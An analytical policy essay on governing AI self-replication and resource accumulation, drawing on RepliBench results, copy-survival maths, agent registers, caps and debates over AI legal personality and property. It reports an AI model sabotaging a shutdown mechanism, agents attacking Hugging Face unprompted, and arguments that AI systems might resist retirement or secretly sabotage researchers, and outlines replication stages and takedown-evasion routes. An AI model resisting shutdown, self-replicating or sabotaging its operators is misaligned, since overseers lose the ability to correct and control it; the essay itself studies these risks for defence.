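Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in December 2024 that AI systems had already crossed the red line on self-replication. They ran two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in agent software and told them to copy themselves. They reported that Llama produced a separate working copy in half of its trials and Qwen in 90 per cent.

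The dispute is over how to interpret these numbers, because the agents already had the weights and a machine they could use freely, so the task resembled installing a program. They did not have to obtain guarded files, pay for a server or avoid notice. The experiment is good evidence that fairly small open models could do the mechanical part of copying, but weak evidence that they could spread across the internet against people's wishes.

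The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers more of the sequence with a set of tests called RepliBench. The tests include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60 per cent. These 11 evaluations cover four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining compute, copying onto that compute and staying there.

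The rise is steep, but a model that scores 60 per cent has a lower chance than that of escaping. AISI used simplified versions of the real tasks. The best models did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and compute, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep their access. A real agent would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages, its chance of completing all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent.

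That low figure is less reassuring if the agent can try again. Ten independent attempts at 13 per cent each would give it about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A high failure rate protects people only if failed attempts raise an alarm, so hosts and operators should have to report them. (EU incident reporting already covers some cases in which a model copies itself out.)

AISI's figures may also understate what models can do. When its researchers improved the instructions and tools around one leading model, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The replication results end in the third quarter of 2025, and AISI described the trend as still upward. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) claimed that models can replicate themselves without human help once researchers tell them to.

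All of these tests measure ability and provide little evidence of whether an agent would copy itself unprompted. AISI defines self-replication as something a model does without an explicit prompt, so an agent that copies itself on instruction has shown only the skill. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not mean that a model could replicate in practice or would try to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there is "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts.

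That finding predates the Hugging Face attack, in which agents did several dangerous things that nobody had asked for. The attack is not an example of self-replication, but it makes the lack of spontaneous attempts in earlier tests less reassuring. A criminal could also tell an agent to copy itself, and then it would not matter whether the agent would have tried without being told.

### When a line of copies survives

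Suppose an agent does begin to copy itself. Qu and colleagues give a condition for when its line of copies becomes hard to end:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which working new instances come online, and λ_takedown is the rate at which people remove them.

These figures are invented to illustrate the condition. Ten instances run independently. Each starts an average of 0.7 new ones a day, and hosting companies remove each at a rate of 0.6 a day. The expected number of instances therefore grows at a rate of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 per instance per day and equals 10e^(0.1t) after t days. It doubles in ln 2 / 0.1, or about 7 days, and reaches about 200 after 30 days.

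The line could still die out by luck. Let q be the probability that one instance and all its descendants eventually disappear. The first thing that happens to an instance is either its removal, with probability 0.6/1.3, or the start of a new copy, with probability 0.7/1.3. After a new copy starts, there are two lines, and both have to die out, which has probability q². So

q = 0.6/1.3 + (0.7/1.3)q²

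This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = 0.6/0.7. When copies appear faster than people remove them, the smaller one is correct, so a single instance has about an 86 per cent chance of leaving no lasting line. The probability that all ten leave none is (0.6/0.7)¹⁰, or about 21 per cent. Early action therefore matters a great deal, because a line that would probably die out when it has one member will probably last once it has ten.

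If the two rates are reversed, the copies are certain to die out. The expected number running halves about every 7 days, but the ten instances still produce about 60 more copies on average before none are left.

A fairly small improvement in enforcement can make this difference. At a removal rate of 0.6 a day, an instance lasts 40 hours on average. If the spawn rate stayed at 0.7 a day, hosts would only have to cut that average to below about 34 hours to make extinction certain. A law on replication should therefore address how fast hosts respond, and a regulator could test this with drills.

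Real copies would not behave so neatly. If they shared a password or a wallet, one intervention could stop many at once. They could also gather on a few hosts that ignore all requests, where the takedown rate is close to zero, and restart the rest of the line from there. Even if every running copy were stopped, anyone who had kept the weights could restart the line. But no line could double every week for long, because money and available servers would run out.

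### Identity checks and fast removal

Hosting companies can slow the spawning of copies by checking who rents their machines, and can speed up removal by acting on reports. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was about foreign misuse of American computers, but the same checks would make it harder for an agent without a human sponsor to rent a server.

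Identity checks might not hinder a model enough. RepliBench tests skills that include passing these checks and buying compute, and AISI found models strongest at the early stages of replication. A check that only asks for a name and a document will probably become less effective as models improve. A payment method that a bank has tied to a real person is harder to fake, but agents can avoid needing one by using services that accept cryptocurrency. Identity checks are still worth having because they make each new copy slower and more expensive to start, but a government should not rely on them alone.

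Removing accounts quickly can harm innocent customers. Suppose a host has a million customers, of whom 100 are unauthorised agents, and its detector flags 99 per cent of the agents and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 99 agents and about 1,000 ordinary customers, so roughly ten in eleven flagged accounts will belong to innocent customers. If the host deletes the accounts at once, a clinic may lose its booking system and a newspaper its archive. The host should instead freeze a suspicious account, keep its contents and let the customer reach a human reviewer within hours. Freezing stops an agent as well as deletion does, so it is preferable under the necessity test.

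### How many AIs are there?

A limit on copies requires a way to count them. *How to Count AIs* gives the example of a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant fix a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI visits because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The small agents no longer exist, and the logs show a version of the assistant that nobody admits to running. The assistant and its seventeen copies might count as one agent or as eighteen.

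Copies are also hard to count in an ordinary data centre. Suppose a company loads one set of weights across eight chips and runs 200 conversations at once, each with an agent doing a different job. An inspector could count one running model, eight chips or 200 agents. If the law allowed 100 running copies of a model, the company could stay within the limit and still add agents by fitting more conversations into each copy. A rule about agents should therefore count each task that has its own instructions and its own access to tools, since that is what can act in the world.

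Even that unit is hard to define. A copy may include only the weights, or also the instructions or the whole history of a conversation. If an agent receives new weights and later a new memory, it is unclear whether its original permit still covers it. Some instances exist for seconds, so a monthly inspection would miss them. Models from several companies can also work together so closely that they behave as one agent. No one can yet read a system's goals from its weights to find out which instances belong together.

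*How to Count AIs* distinguishes two purposes of counting. *Thin* identity connects each action of an AI system to a responsible person. *Thick* identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can deter the systems themselves. The article compares this second task to dealing with identical twins. If Anna always takes the blame for Betty's actions, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, one can confess while the other carries on.

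A copying permit needs only thin identity, because it binds the people who run and host agents. An inspector has to know who is responsible for an instance, whether that person approved it and how to stop it. This does not require a theory of where one agent ends and another begins. Thick identity is necessary only if the law tries to punish or reward agents directly, as the article proposes to do through companies run by AI agents.

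### A register of agents

The article proposes a national register. Each entry would contain a public key, a code that others can use to check a digital signature. A bank could check an agent's signature in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks the identity of a website. An entry could also limit what the agent may do, for example by letting it spend up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date.

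Permission to copy could be another such entry, such as "may start up to 20 helpers until 1 March". The law would have to require a separate credential for each instance, since otherwise a thousand copies could share one valid signature. Qu and colleagues warn that when an agent's offspring change their strategies over months, their behaviour may no longer resemble the original design, making it hard to trace harm back to a person. Registration through a chain of credentials would preserve that link, at least for agents whose owners obey the law.

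*How to Count AIs* doubts that enough people would register voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an automated car, for example, has no chance to check its credentials first. Some agents will lie about their identity, and some of their customers will prefer not to know. The article therefore proposes a law that requires agents to register before they take significant actions, requires businesses to check that they have, and penalizes either for failing to do so. It also describes a lighter version that covers only high-risk areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. A government should start with the lighter version, because an agent that books restaurant tables for its owner poses too little danger to justify a national register.

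### What the rules would cost in privacy

A register could protect its users' privacy fairly well. Under the article's proposal, a business would learn that an agent has a valid registration but would not normally learn who owns it. Card payments already work this way, since a shop sees that a card is valid while the bank knows the holder. But the article also proposes making changes of ownership public, like land sales, which would undermine this privacy because a business could look up the owner. An opposition group whose agent distributes its leaflets would be easy to identify. The register should therefore keep owners' names sealed and release them only on a court order, which would still let an injured person find someone to sue.

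Identity checks at cloud companies affect more people, including many who have nothing to do with AI. A journalist may rent a server under a false name to avoid arrest by her government, and a refugee may have no identity papers. A proportionate rule would check only customers who rent machines powerful enough to run capable agents, not those who host ordinary websites. Like a compute cap, this threshold will miss more agents as models become more efficient. The legislature, not an agency, should decide whether to lower it. Hosts and inspectors should not have access to what a customer writes without specific evidence against that customer.

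### Publishing a model's weights

Open publication is the hardest of the four acts to fit into a replication rule. Once a company posts a model's weights, it cannot limit how many people run them. AISI reports that users can cheaply remove a published model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring. It also reports that the developer cannot repair the model's weaknesses, because it no longer hosts the model.

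A ban on publishing model weights would harm research, small companies and privacy. Scientists need the weights to study how models work, and small companies can build on a published model without asking a large rival for access. A doctor can run one on her own computer without sending patients' details to anyone. A ban would push more people towards services that keep records of what they ask.

The risk also differs greatly between models. If a model cannot manage the later stages of self-replication even with good software around it, the risk of runaway copies is no reason to keep its weights secret. For a model that can, a state could first ask for milder measures than secrecy, such as delaying the release while hosts prepare. AISI mentions early evidence that developers can keep a model from learning some harmful skills by removing certain data before training, though nobody knows how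 well this works in practice. This method would be difficult to apply to replication because the skills needed overlap so much with ordinary programming.

A restriction on publication would mostly just delay others, because better methods soon let them build what one company withholds. AISI calls this delay an *adaptation buffer*, during which people can strengthen their defences before a dangerous capability becomes cheap. A one-year delay might be proportionate if cloud companies used it to learn how to remove rogue agents within hours. A permanent ban would be much harder to defend, especially if nobody used the time to strengthen defences.

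So a replication rule should not cover publication. A state that wants to restrict the release of a particular model should use a separate law, with test results for that model and an end date.

### Would an AI system want a successor?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that capable agents would often have good reason not to seek copies or better versions of themselves, although much of the concern about replication and self-improvement assumes that they will. Salib, a law professor and co-author of *How to Count AIs*, uses words like "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would behave and does not claim that it has feelings.

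People worry that a more capable system with different goals would compete with them and win. Salib observes that an AI system would face the same danger from its own successor. Suppose a system was trained with rewards for the paper clips it made itself. If it gives a more capable successor the same kind of goal, the successor will try to use all the steel for its own clips.

The first system could try to avoid this by having both systems pursue a shared reward. Salib replies that systems often learn to value something other than what the reward measures. In one experiment he cites, an AI learned to collect keys and open chests where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless. Similarly, the first paper clip system might have learned to value bending wire and its successor casting metal,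 so the first would count a world full of cast paper clips as a failure.

Exact copies of a system can be rivals, even though having the same goals seems to make them safer. If the goal is to maximise the metal that *this* system bends, each copy aims to maximise only the metal it bends itself. Salib expects such self-referential goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself.

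Salib's forecast depends on AI systems acquiring three abilities in this order: recognising the risk from a successor, improving themselves, and making a successor share their goals. He expects this order because most people can understand the risk, only a few experts can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. A system of roughly human ability would therefore see the danger before it could remove it, and would hold back from improving itself. If the choice were left to AI systems, he predicts, progress would level off for a time at about that point. He thinks they might also find it easier than people do to agree on restraint, since they could show each other their code.

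The argument usefully corrects the view that every capable system would improve itself as soon as it could, but it can be rational to take a risk one recognises. Let w be how much of its goal a system expects to achieve if it builds nothing, V how much it expects to achieve if it builds a successor that shares its goal, and p the probability that the successor does share it. Building a successor is worthwhile when pV > w, assuming that one with other goals would achieve nothing the first system values. With w = 1 and V = 5, the system should not build one unless p is above 20 per cent. But if its developer plans to retire it next month, w may be only 0.1, and a 3 per cent chance is enough. Salib notes that people stop running obsolete models and argues that this gives AI systems a motive to obstruct human research, but it could equally give them a motive to gamble on a successor.

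Some evidence also suggests that copies don't always treat each other as rivals. *How to Count AIs* describes tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy, those that had already resisted shutdown resisted more. The article takes this as a sign that at least some models extend their concern to their copies. The evidence is not strong, because a change of wording can affect a model in other ways. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also shared their notes freely, but this may be because they had similar tasks and each could gain from what the others found.

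The greatest limitation of Salib's argument is that people can build successors whatever their AI systems prefer. He excludes AI tools that people use to improve AI, and accepts that people could push capability further themselves or let millions of human-level instances work together. These cases are closer to how companies now work, with models like Claude writing most of the code under human direction. A model that follows instructions will help to build its replacement even if a perfectly self-interested agent would refuse. The argument therefore gives some reason to worry less about unauthorised self-improvement, but little reason to worry less about the authorised kind.

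Salib suggests that AI systems might corrupt researchers' data, plant errors in their code or damage their hardware to prevent the creation of a more capable rival. He presents this as a way AI systems could save people from building superintelligence, but a system that secretly sabotages its operators is already out of their control. If he is right, a laboratory that lets AI agents do its research would have to look for sabotage as well as unauthorised copies. A rule that agents may not copy themselves without approval would do very little harm if they turned out not to want to copy themselves.

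## Accumulation: money, computing power and legal personality

Every extra copy of an agent needs a server that somebody has to pay for, so a limit on what agents may hold also limits how far they can spread. But most of the money, compute and data that AI systems bring in goes to the companies and governments that run them. A trading firm could run 10,000 agents, keep every account in its own name, and become rich enough to buy its competitors. Because the agents would own nothing, a law that dealt only with agents' holdings would not affect the firm.

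### Agents, companies and states

For now, accumulation by companies and states endangers people's rights far more than accumulation by AI agents. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). In an open letter a week later, he warned that humanity depends almost entirely on a few powerful companies, mainly in the United States and China (reported by El Balad).

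"Almost unlimited" is an overstatement, because courts and tax offices still have some power over these men. But the dependence is real: if millions of people read the news and apply for jobs through one company's assistant, the company can change what they see or pass on what they ask. In November 2025 Türk named privacy, political participation, free expression and work as the rights under threat, according to an agency report on SpaceDaily.

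A state can accumulate data and access that no company could buy, because it can compel people to hand them over. Today, a government that wants to follow every protester needs thousands of officials, some of whom will refuse or talk to a journalist. If it had enough compute, and AI agents with access to tax, health and police records, it would need very few officials.

An agent's savings are tiny compared with the resources of companies and states, but if the agent has lost its owner, nobody answers for what it does with its money. A company has directors, an address and bank accounts that a court can freeze, and a state has treaty obligations. An agent without an owner has none of these. Rules for agents are worth passing early, while that is easy, because they would be hard to enforce later, but they address the smaller part of the problem.

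### When an agent can pay its own way

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least covers its running costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue. The costs are inference (running the model), outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

Two figures they cite illustrate the condition. A LinkedIn user reported that an agent had written and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. At those rates, an agent would pay $168 for a week of continuous inference and have $32 left for tools, servers, fees and retries. If inference cost $2 an hour instead, the agent would lose $136 a week before paying for anything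 else. The $32 is not an actual agent's profit, because the two figures come from unrelated systems, one described in a social media post and the other by its seller.

With margins this thin, a small charge can determine whether an agent survives. An identity check that cost $40 a week would turn the $32 surplus into a loss. Qu and colleagues suggest such frictions for fully automated businesses, but they warn that an agent trying to maximise revenue may discover that spam or phishing pays better than honest work. If the charge fell only on lawful trade, it could make crime the agent's only profitable business. Attaching the check to compute would be better, because honest and dishonest agents both have to buy compute.

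An agent can also cover its costs on average and still run out of money. Suppose it earns $400 in half of its weeks and nothing in the others. Its average income is still $200 a week, but inference costs $168 even in a week when it earns nothing, so an agent with $100 in reserve would have to stop before that week ended. Self-funding agents therefore need savings, and a limit on savings would make them fragile without forbidding them to work.

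There is little evidence on what agents earn. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on freelance projects, in which leading agents completed about 2.5 per cent of the work to a professional standard. At that rate, an agent that tried $200 jobs would earn an average of $5 per attempt, and would profit only if each attempt cost less than that. Models have improved a great deal since, so 2.5 per cent is probably too low now. An agent also doesn't need to be good at every kind of job, because it could cover its costs by specialising in one narrow kind of work or by working only when prices are favourable.

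Some agents have become rich without doing much work. In October 2025, the BBC described Truth Terminal, the chatbot with its own cryptocurrency wallet, as a crypto millionaire. Qu and colleagues observe that most such agents depend on one source of income, usually *meme coins*, joke currencies whose price depends on attention. A change in one platform's rules could end that income. As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no comprehensive benchmark that measured agents' revenue and costs together. Regulators need one to judge how close agents are to funding themselves.

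Who controls the surplus matters as much as its size. If all copies of an agent share a wallet with their developer, the developer can cut off their funds, and a court can order the developer to do so. If each copy has its own wallet, neither the developer nor a court can cut off the funds this way. Qu and colleagues also describe a mixed arrangement in which each copy keeps a private wallet and pays a kind of tax to the developer once its balance passes a threshold. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, since developers profit from them. A state could forbid fully independent wallets with little harm to anyone, because hardly any lawful business needs an agent whose money the owner cannot touch.

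### Caps, account holders and access

A *spending cap* limits what an agent may pay out in a day or on one purchase. It works well against mistakes and fraud, because an agent that falls for a fake invoice can lose only its daily allowance. But it doesn't stop accumulation. An agent that earns $200 a week and may spend only $150 saves $2,600 a year. A state that wants to keep agents from growing rich needs a cap on the balance, with any excess going to the owner.

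The cap would have to apply to the combined balance of all one owner's agents, since otherwise 500 cooperating agents with $1,000 each would control $500,000. Large businesses would need higher caps. If a hospital's purchasing agent needed to order $50,000 of equipment in the middle of the night, a duty officer could approve the order in a minute. A balance cap takes no property from anyone, because the owner keeps the money, and it should easily pass the proportionality test if approvals are quick.

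A second rule would require every account that an agent uses to have a named human account holder. Ordinary banking already comes close to this. Banks have to identify their customers, and agents cannot legally hold assets today, as soniafpearson points out in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*. The gap is cryptocurrency, because anyone or anything with the key controls the money and no central office can disable the wallet.

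The agent still has to use its cryptocurrency to buy compute, hardware and electricity from people. The same essay discusses a proposal by Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University to treat an unregistered agent like a ship without a flag. Every law-abiding supplier could turn it away. Some suppliers would still serve it but would probably charge more for the risk, which would raise the costs in the break-even condition.

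An agent could also pay somebody to open an account for it. A student might lend her name for $50 if she risked nothing, so the law should make the account holder liable for what the agent does with the money. That would deter people with something to lose, but not someone who is already bankrupt. Banks would also have to check whether the holder controls the account.

The rule also benefits workers. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform on which agents hire people for physical jobs. A courier who delivers a parcel for an agent has a right to her pay, and she needs someone to claim it from if the agent shuts down.

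*Access rights* are a resource too, and an agent can build them up without anyone noticing. Suppose an assistant gets access to its owner's email in January to sort invoices, to her calendar in March, and to her bank's website in June, where it is allowed to see the balance but not make payments. Each permission seems harmless on its own, but many banks let customers reset their passwords by email, so an assistant that can read her email may be able to give itself the right to make payments. Security engineers follow the principle of *least privilege*, under which a program gets only the access its current task requires. An agent's permissions should also expire when the task ends, and someone should review them together rather than one at a time.

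Limits on access should take priority over limits on money. Restricting access would have helped in the case of the dam whose gates an agent could open, where no spending cap would have. Access limits also interfere very little with anyone's rights, because the owner can always grant access again.

### Competition law for the owners

None of these rules applies to the trading firm with 10,000 agents. The usual tool against private economic power is competition law. In the United States and the European Union, it allows companies to be large but forbids them to fix prices with rivals or abuse a dominant position, and it lets authorities block mergers that would seriously weaken competition.

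An authority could use these powers to stop a cloud company from buying a leading AI developer, or to make the cloud company rent chips to its competitors on fair terms. Legislators could add a right to move an assistant's memory to another company. Marta's assistant has ten years of notes about her Parkinson's disease, and if she couldn't take them with her, she could hardly leave her provider, however badly it treated her.

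However, competition law protects markets, and it protects people's rights only indirectly. Ten competing companies might all sell their users' location data. More competition can also worsen the race between developers. Reporter.gr's *ΟΗΕ* reports that Türk wants the countries that host the largest companies to align their rules, so that international competition does not loosen them. An agreement between rivals to slow down, like the one Amodei proposes, closely resembles the agreements that competition authorities investigate. A government that wants both competition and a coordinated slowdown would need a narrow exemption for safety agreements, and someone outside the industry would have to check that companies were not using it to protect their profits.

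Competition law does not restrain what a state accumulates for itself, but human rights law does, because it binds states directly. Each new pool of data or power to monitor people must pass the proportionality test, and courts should be able to hear complaints about it. The test works badly when a government builds up its access in small steps, for the same reason that the owner of the assistant missed the danger in her email. Parliament should therefore regularly examine the government's agents and their access as a whole.

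### The case against legal personality

A *legal person* can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Companies are legal persons even though nobody thinks they have feelings, so whether AI systems should be legal persons is a separate question from whether they are conscious.

Politicians disagree about whether AI systems should have legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots. In the summer of 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies and bear responsibility for them. But lawmakers in a handful of US states have introduced bills to bar AI systems from legal personhood, as soniafpearson recounts. In his letter, Türk also opposes legal personhood for AI and says people should remain fully responsible for what AI systems do.

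Opponents rely mainly on two premises. One is that legal penalties do not work on machines. Replying to Milei, the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. Milei answered that an agent might value its resources and survival, so bankruptcy or confiscation could deter it. Harari's question is a good one about today's agents, but the part about money assumes the point in dispute, because an agent has no money to lose only as long as the law stops it from owning any.

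The other premise is that legal personality would shield the people behind the machine. A fraudster could set up an agent as a legal person, let it cheat pensioners, move the profits elsewhere and leave the victims to sue an agent with no money. Qu and colleagues share this worry about full personhood, although they see some use for a limited kind. Under existing law, victims can often sue the people behind a machine without the machine being a legal person. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability claim against a chatbot's developers, brought by the family of a teenager who died by suicide.

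The difficult cases are those with no human defendant within reach. The owner may be dead, live in North Korea, or be a shell company with no assets. Thousands of people also run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with nearly the same settings. If one of these agents does serious damage, it is not obvious that its owner was more careless than the rest. Without someone to pay compensation, a victim's right to an effective remedy has little practical value.

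There are also ways to pay the victim without giving the agent legal personality. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to satisfy a claim, even if its owner is unknown or insolvent. A law could likewise let courts freeze and seize the money an agent controls without giving the agent a right to own it. Qu and colleagues similarly recommend attaching obligations to an agent's funds, while keeping liability for anyone who materially helped to deploy the agent or benefited from its deployment. This approach compensates the victim at less risk than personality does, but only if the agent has money where a court can reach it.

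### Giving AI systems something to lose

The most developed argument for AI property is based on human safety, not compensation. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that people would be safer if advanced AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. The argument concerns systems of roughly human ability that make long-term plans and have goals that differ from people's. It does not depend on whether such systems are conscious.

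They model the relationship as a game in which each side can either attack the other (try to disempower it permanently) or leave it alone. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by holding back. Salib and Goldstein think that current law creates this *prisoner's dilemma* because it lets a company delete or retrain an AI system whose goals the company dislikes. Such a system expects to be switched off whether or not it behaves, so a threat of punishment gives it almost no extra reason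 to behave.

In their view, a right not to be switched off would not solve the problem on its own. It burdens people and brings them little in return, so an AI system would expect them to withdraw it once the burden became heavy. A contract not to attack would be worthless too, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

They propose ordinary trade instead. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. If every exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges bring each of them 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Peace then becomes a stable outcome. Mutual attack is still stable too, since neither side wants to be the only peaceful one, but both sides gain much more from peace.

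Salib and Goldstein leave out *discounting*, the lower value of gains that come later or may never come, and write that including it would generally just require more exchanges. This is wrong in their own model. Let d be the chance, after each exchange, that trade ends for good. The expected total from trading is then 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.0006. If d is one in a thousand, the total is 3,000, and further exchanges cannot raise it. For a system that trades once a day, the partnership would then last nearly three years on average, which is longer than AI companies tend to keep a model before replacing it.

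The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold means little. But whatever the numbers, property gives a system a reason to keep the peace only if the system expects to exist long enough to use it. Salib and Goldstein partly address this, because the right to sue would also protect an AI system against intentional or reckless destruction. A developer could then no longer retire an old model at will, which is a much bigger concession than letting the model hold a bank account. This protection would also weaken the power to shut systems down, on which most other safety proposals rely.

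The argument also holds only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they would, because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose an AI system could spend an hour either on research worth $1,000 or on repairing its servers, and a technician would need two hours for the repair at $30 an hour. Although the system is faster, it gains $940 by paying her $60 and doing the research. Hiring her can remain worthwhile however capable the system becomes. It stops being worthwhile if people and AI systems compete for something that both need, such as energy, and the technician's share is worth more to the system than her work. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would then no longer protect anyone.

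They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but the people in these groups had similar abilities, could not copy themselves and did not expect to be far more powerful in ten years.

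### Whether property would make AI systems more dangerous

An AI system with property rights could use its earnings to buy compute, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein take this objection seriously, but reply that rights make little difference to weak systems, which people can control anyway, or to overwhelmingly powerful ones, which would have no reason to trade. Rights matter for the systems in between, which in their model would attack at once if they had no rights. Giving these systems rights can therefore at worst delay the conflict.

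A delay can be very dangerous, however, if the system uses it to become overwhelmingly powerful. Salib and Goldstein concede this and would combine the rights with duties. An AI system could own money but could not use it to improve itself without human oversight, buy weapons or gain political influence. It might also have to report how it used its compute. Penalties would depend on how far a breach had moved the system towards escaping control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. So the leading advocates of AI property also want limits on accumulation, and they disagree with Türk less than it seems. They would let AI systems hold wealth but restrict how they spend it, while he would not recognise them as holders at all.

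Salib and Goldstein would rather grant the rights too early than too late, because people give something up by granting them early, which makes the grant a believable sign of goodwill. They expect that people would unite to revoke the rights if AI systems did something terrible. This seems too optimistic, because by then AI systems might employ thousands of people, owe money to banks and have skilled lawyers, and many voters would lose income if the rights were revoked. Property rights are much easier to grant later than to take back, which counts in favour of waiting.

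The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test, so a fine would have deterred them only if losing money had lowered their scores. For agents that pursue a narrow goal in a closed test, better isolation would be far more effective than giving them bank accounts. The proposal fits agents with long-term plans that money can advance, and it would be sensible to find out how common such agents are before changing property law.

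### Companies run by AI agents

*How to Count AIs*, by Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel, offers a compromise. AI systems would own nothing themselves but would manage "algorithmic corporations", or *A-corps*, which could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each A-corp would need identifiable human owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

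The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, and only actions that carried the certificate would bind the A-corp. The manager could pass limited permissions to other agents. Since the A-corp would hold the money and compute the manager needs for its goals, the manager would have a reason to choose these agents carefully, audit them and avoid lawsuits. An A-corp with a careless manager would lose its assets to damages or embezzlement and eventually fail. Over time, according to the article, the surviving A-corps would be those that pursue consistent goals and respond to the threat of liability.

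This answers much of the case against legal personality, because a human owner can still be held responsible. But because it relies on an owner, it does little about agents that have none, as soniafpearson objects. Such an agent would have no one to register its A-corp. It could also use several A-corps at once or do its riskier business outside all of them. The company would then pay for some of the harm, while the agent that made the decision continued to operate elsewhere.

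Limited assets are a further problem, which the economist Steven Shavell called the *judgment-proof problem*. Suppose an A-corp has $10,000 and can earn $5,000 from a job that has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, but the A-corp can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is $1,000. An agent that acts only to increase the company's money will take the job. To deter it, the law would have to require the A-corp to hold more than $50,000, or more than $100,000 if victims trace the damage to the right company half the time.

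Compulsory insurance would solve this more cheaply, as it does for drivers. An insurer that had to cover the full $1 million would charge at least $100,000 to insure the job, so the A-corp would turn the job down. But insurers usually judge risk from past claims. If an agent could abandon an A-corp with a bad record and start again under a new name, its premiums would not reflect its conduct. Insurance therefore depends on a register that links an agent's history to a person.

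Fines might change an A-corp's reasons for behaving well, even if it is well funded. An agent that would have refused to leak a patient's file because leaking is wrong may start to weigh the benefit of the leak against the penalty. A cleverer agent might rewrite its own instructions so that fines no longer influence it, although it would then lose money it needs for its goals. These are reasons to use financial penalties as a supplement to good training. As soniafpearson concludes, penalties would work best on agents that already mostly behave well, and hardly at all on malicious ones.

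The two works disagree most sharply about what happens to the whole population of agents. In *How to Count AIs*, competition is helpful because it eliminates badly run A-corps. But the same competition rewards the agents that want money most and have the fewest scruples about getting it, and soniafpearson fears that they would end up with most of the wealth and push others to copy them. Which effect is stronger depends on how reliably courts catch cheats. If they usually do, a good reputation is profitable and the careful A-corps win. Because agents would be so fast and numerous, the courts would probably need AI systems to help with the cases, and someone would have to check those systems too.

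For now, the best course is to deny AI systems legal personality, keep their owners liable and let courts seize the money that agents control. A state that wants to learn more could license a small number of A-corps in one low-risk trade, with full insurance, a cap on assets and no limited liability for owners. This would provide evidence, which both sides lack, on whether agents become more careful when they have something to lose.

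### If some AI systems have moral status

The discussion so far treats AI property as a means to protect people. The answer changes if some AI systems have *moral status*, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Salib and Goldstein set this question aside for two reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether moral status requires only consciousness or also the ability to feel pleasure and pain, and scientists have no settled theory of how either arises. If a system could suffer, a rule that took away its compute would burden the system as well as its owner, and a fair assessment would have to count that burden.

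Moral status would not automatically bring a right to property. A young child has full moral status but cannot sign a lease, and most people think animals deserve protection from cruelty without thinking they should own land. The first claims of an AI system with moral status would probably be to protection from suffering and careless deletion. Salib and Goldstein consider these protections too weak to keep the peace, but a being that can suffer would be owed them even if they made no one safer.

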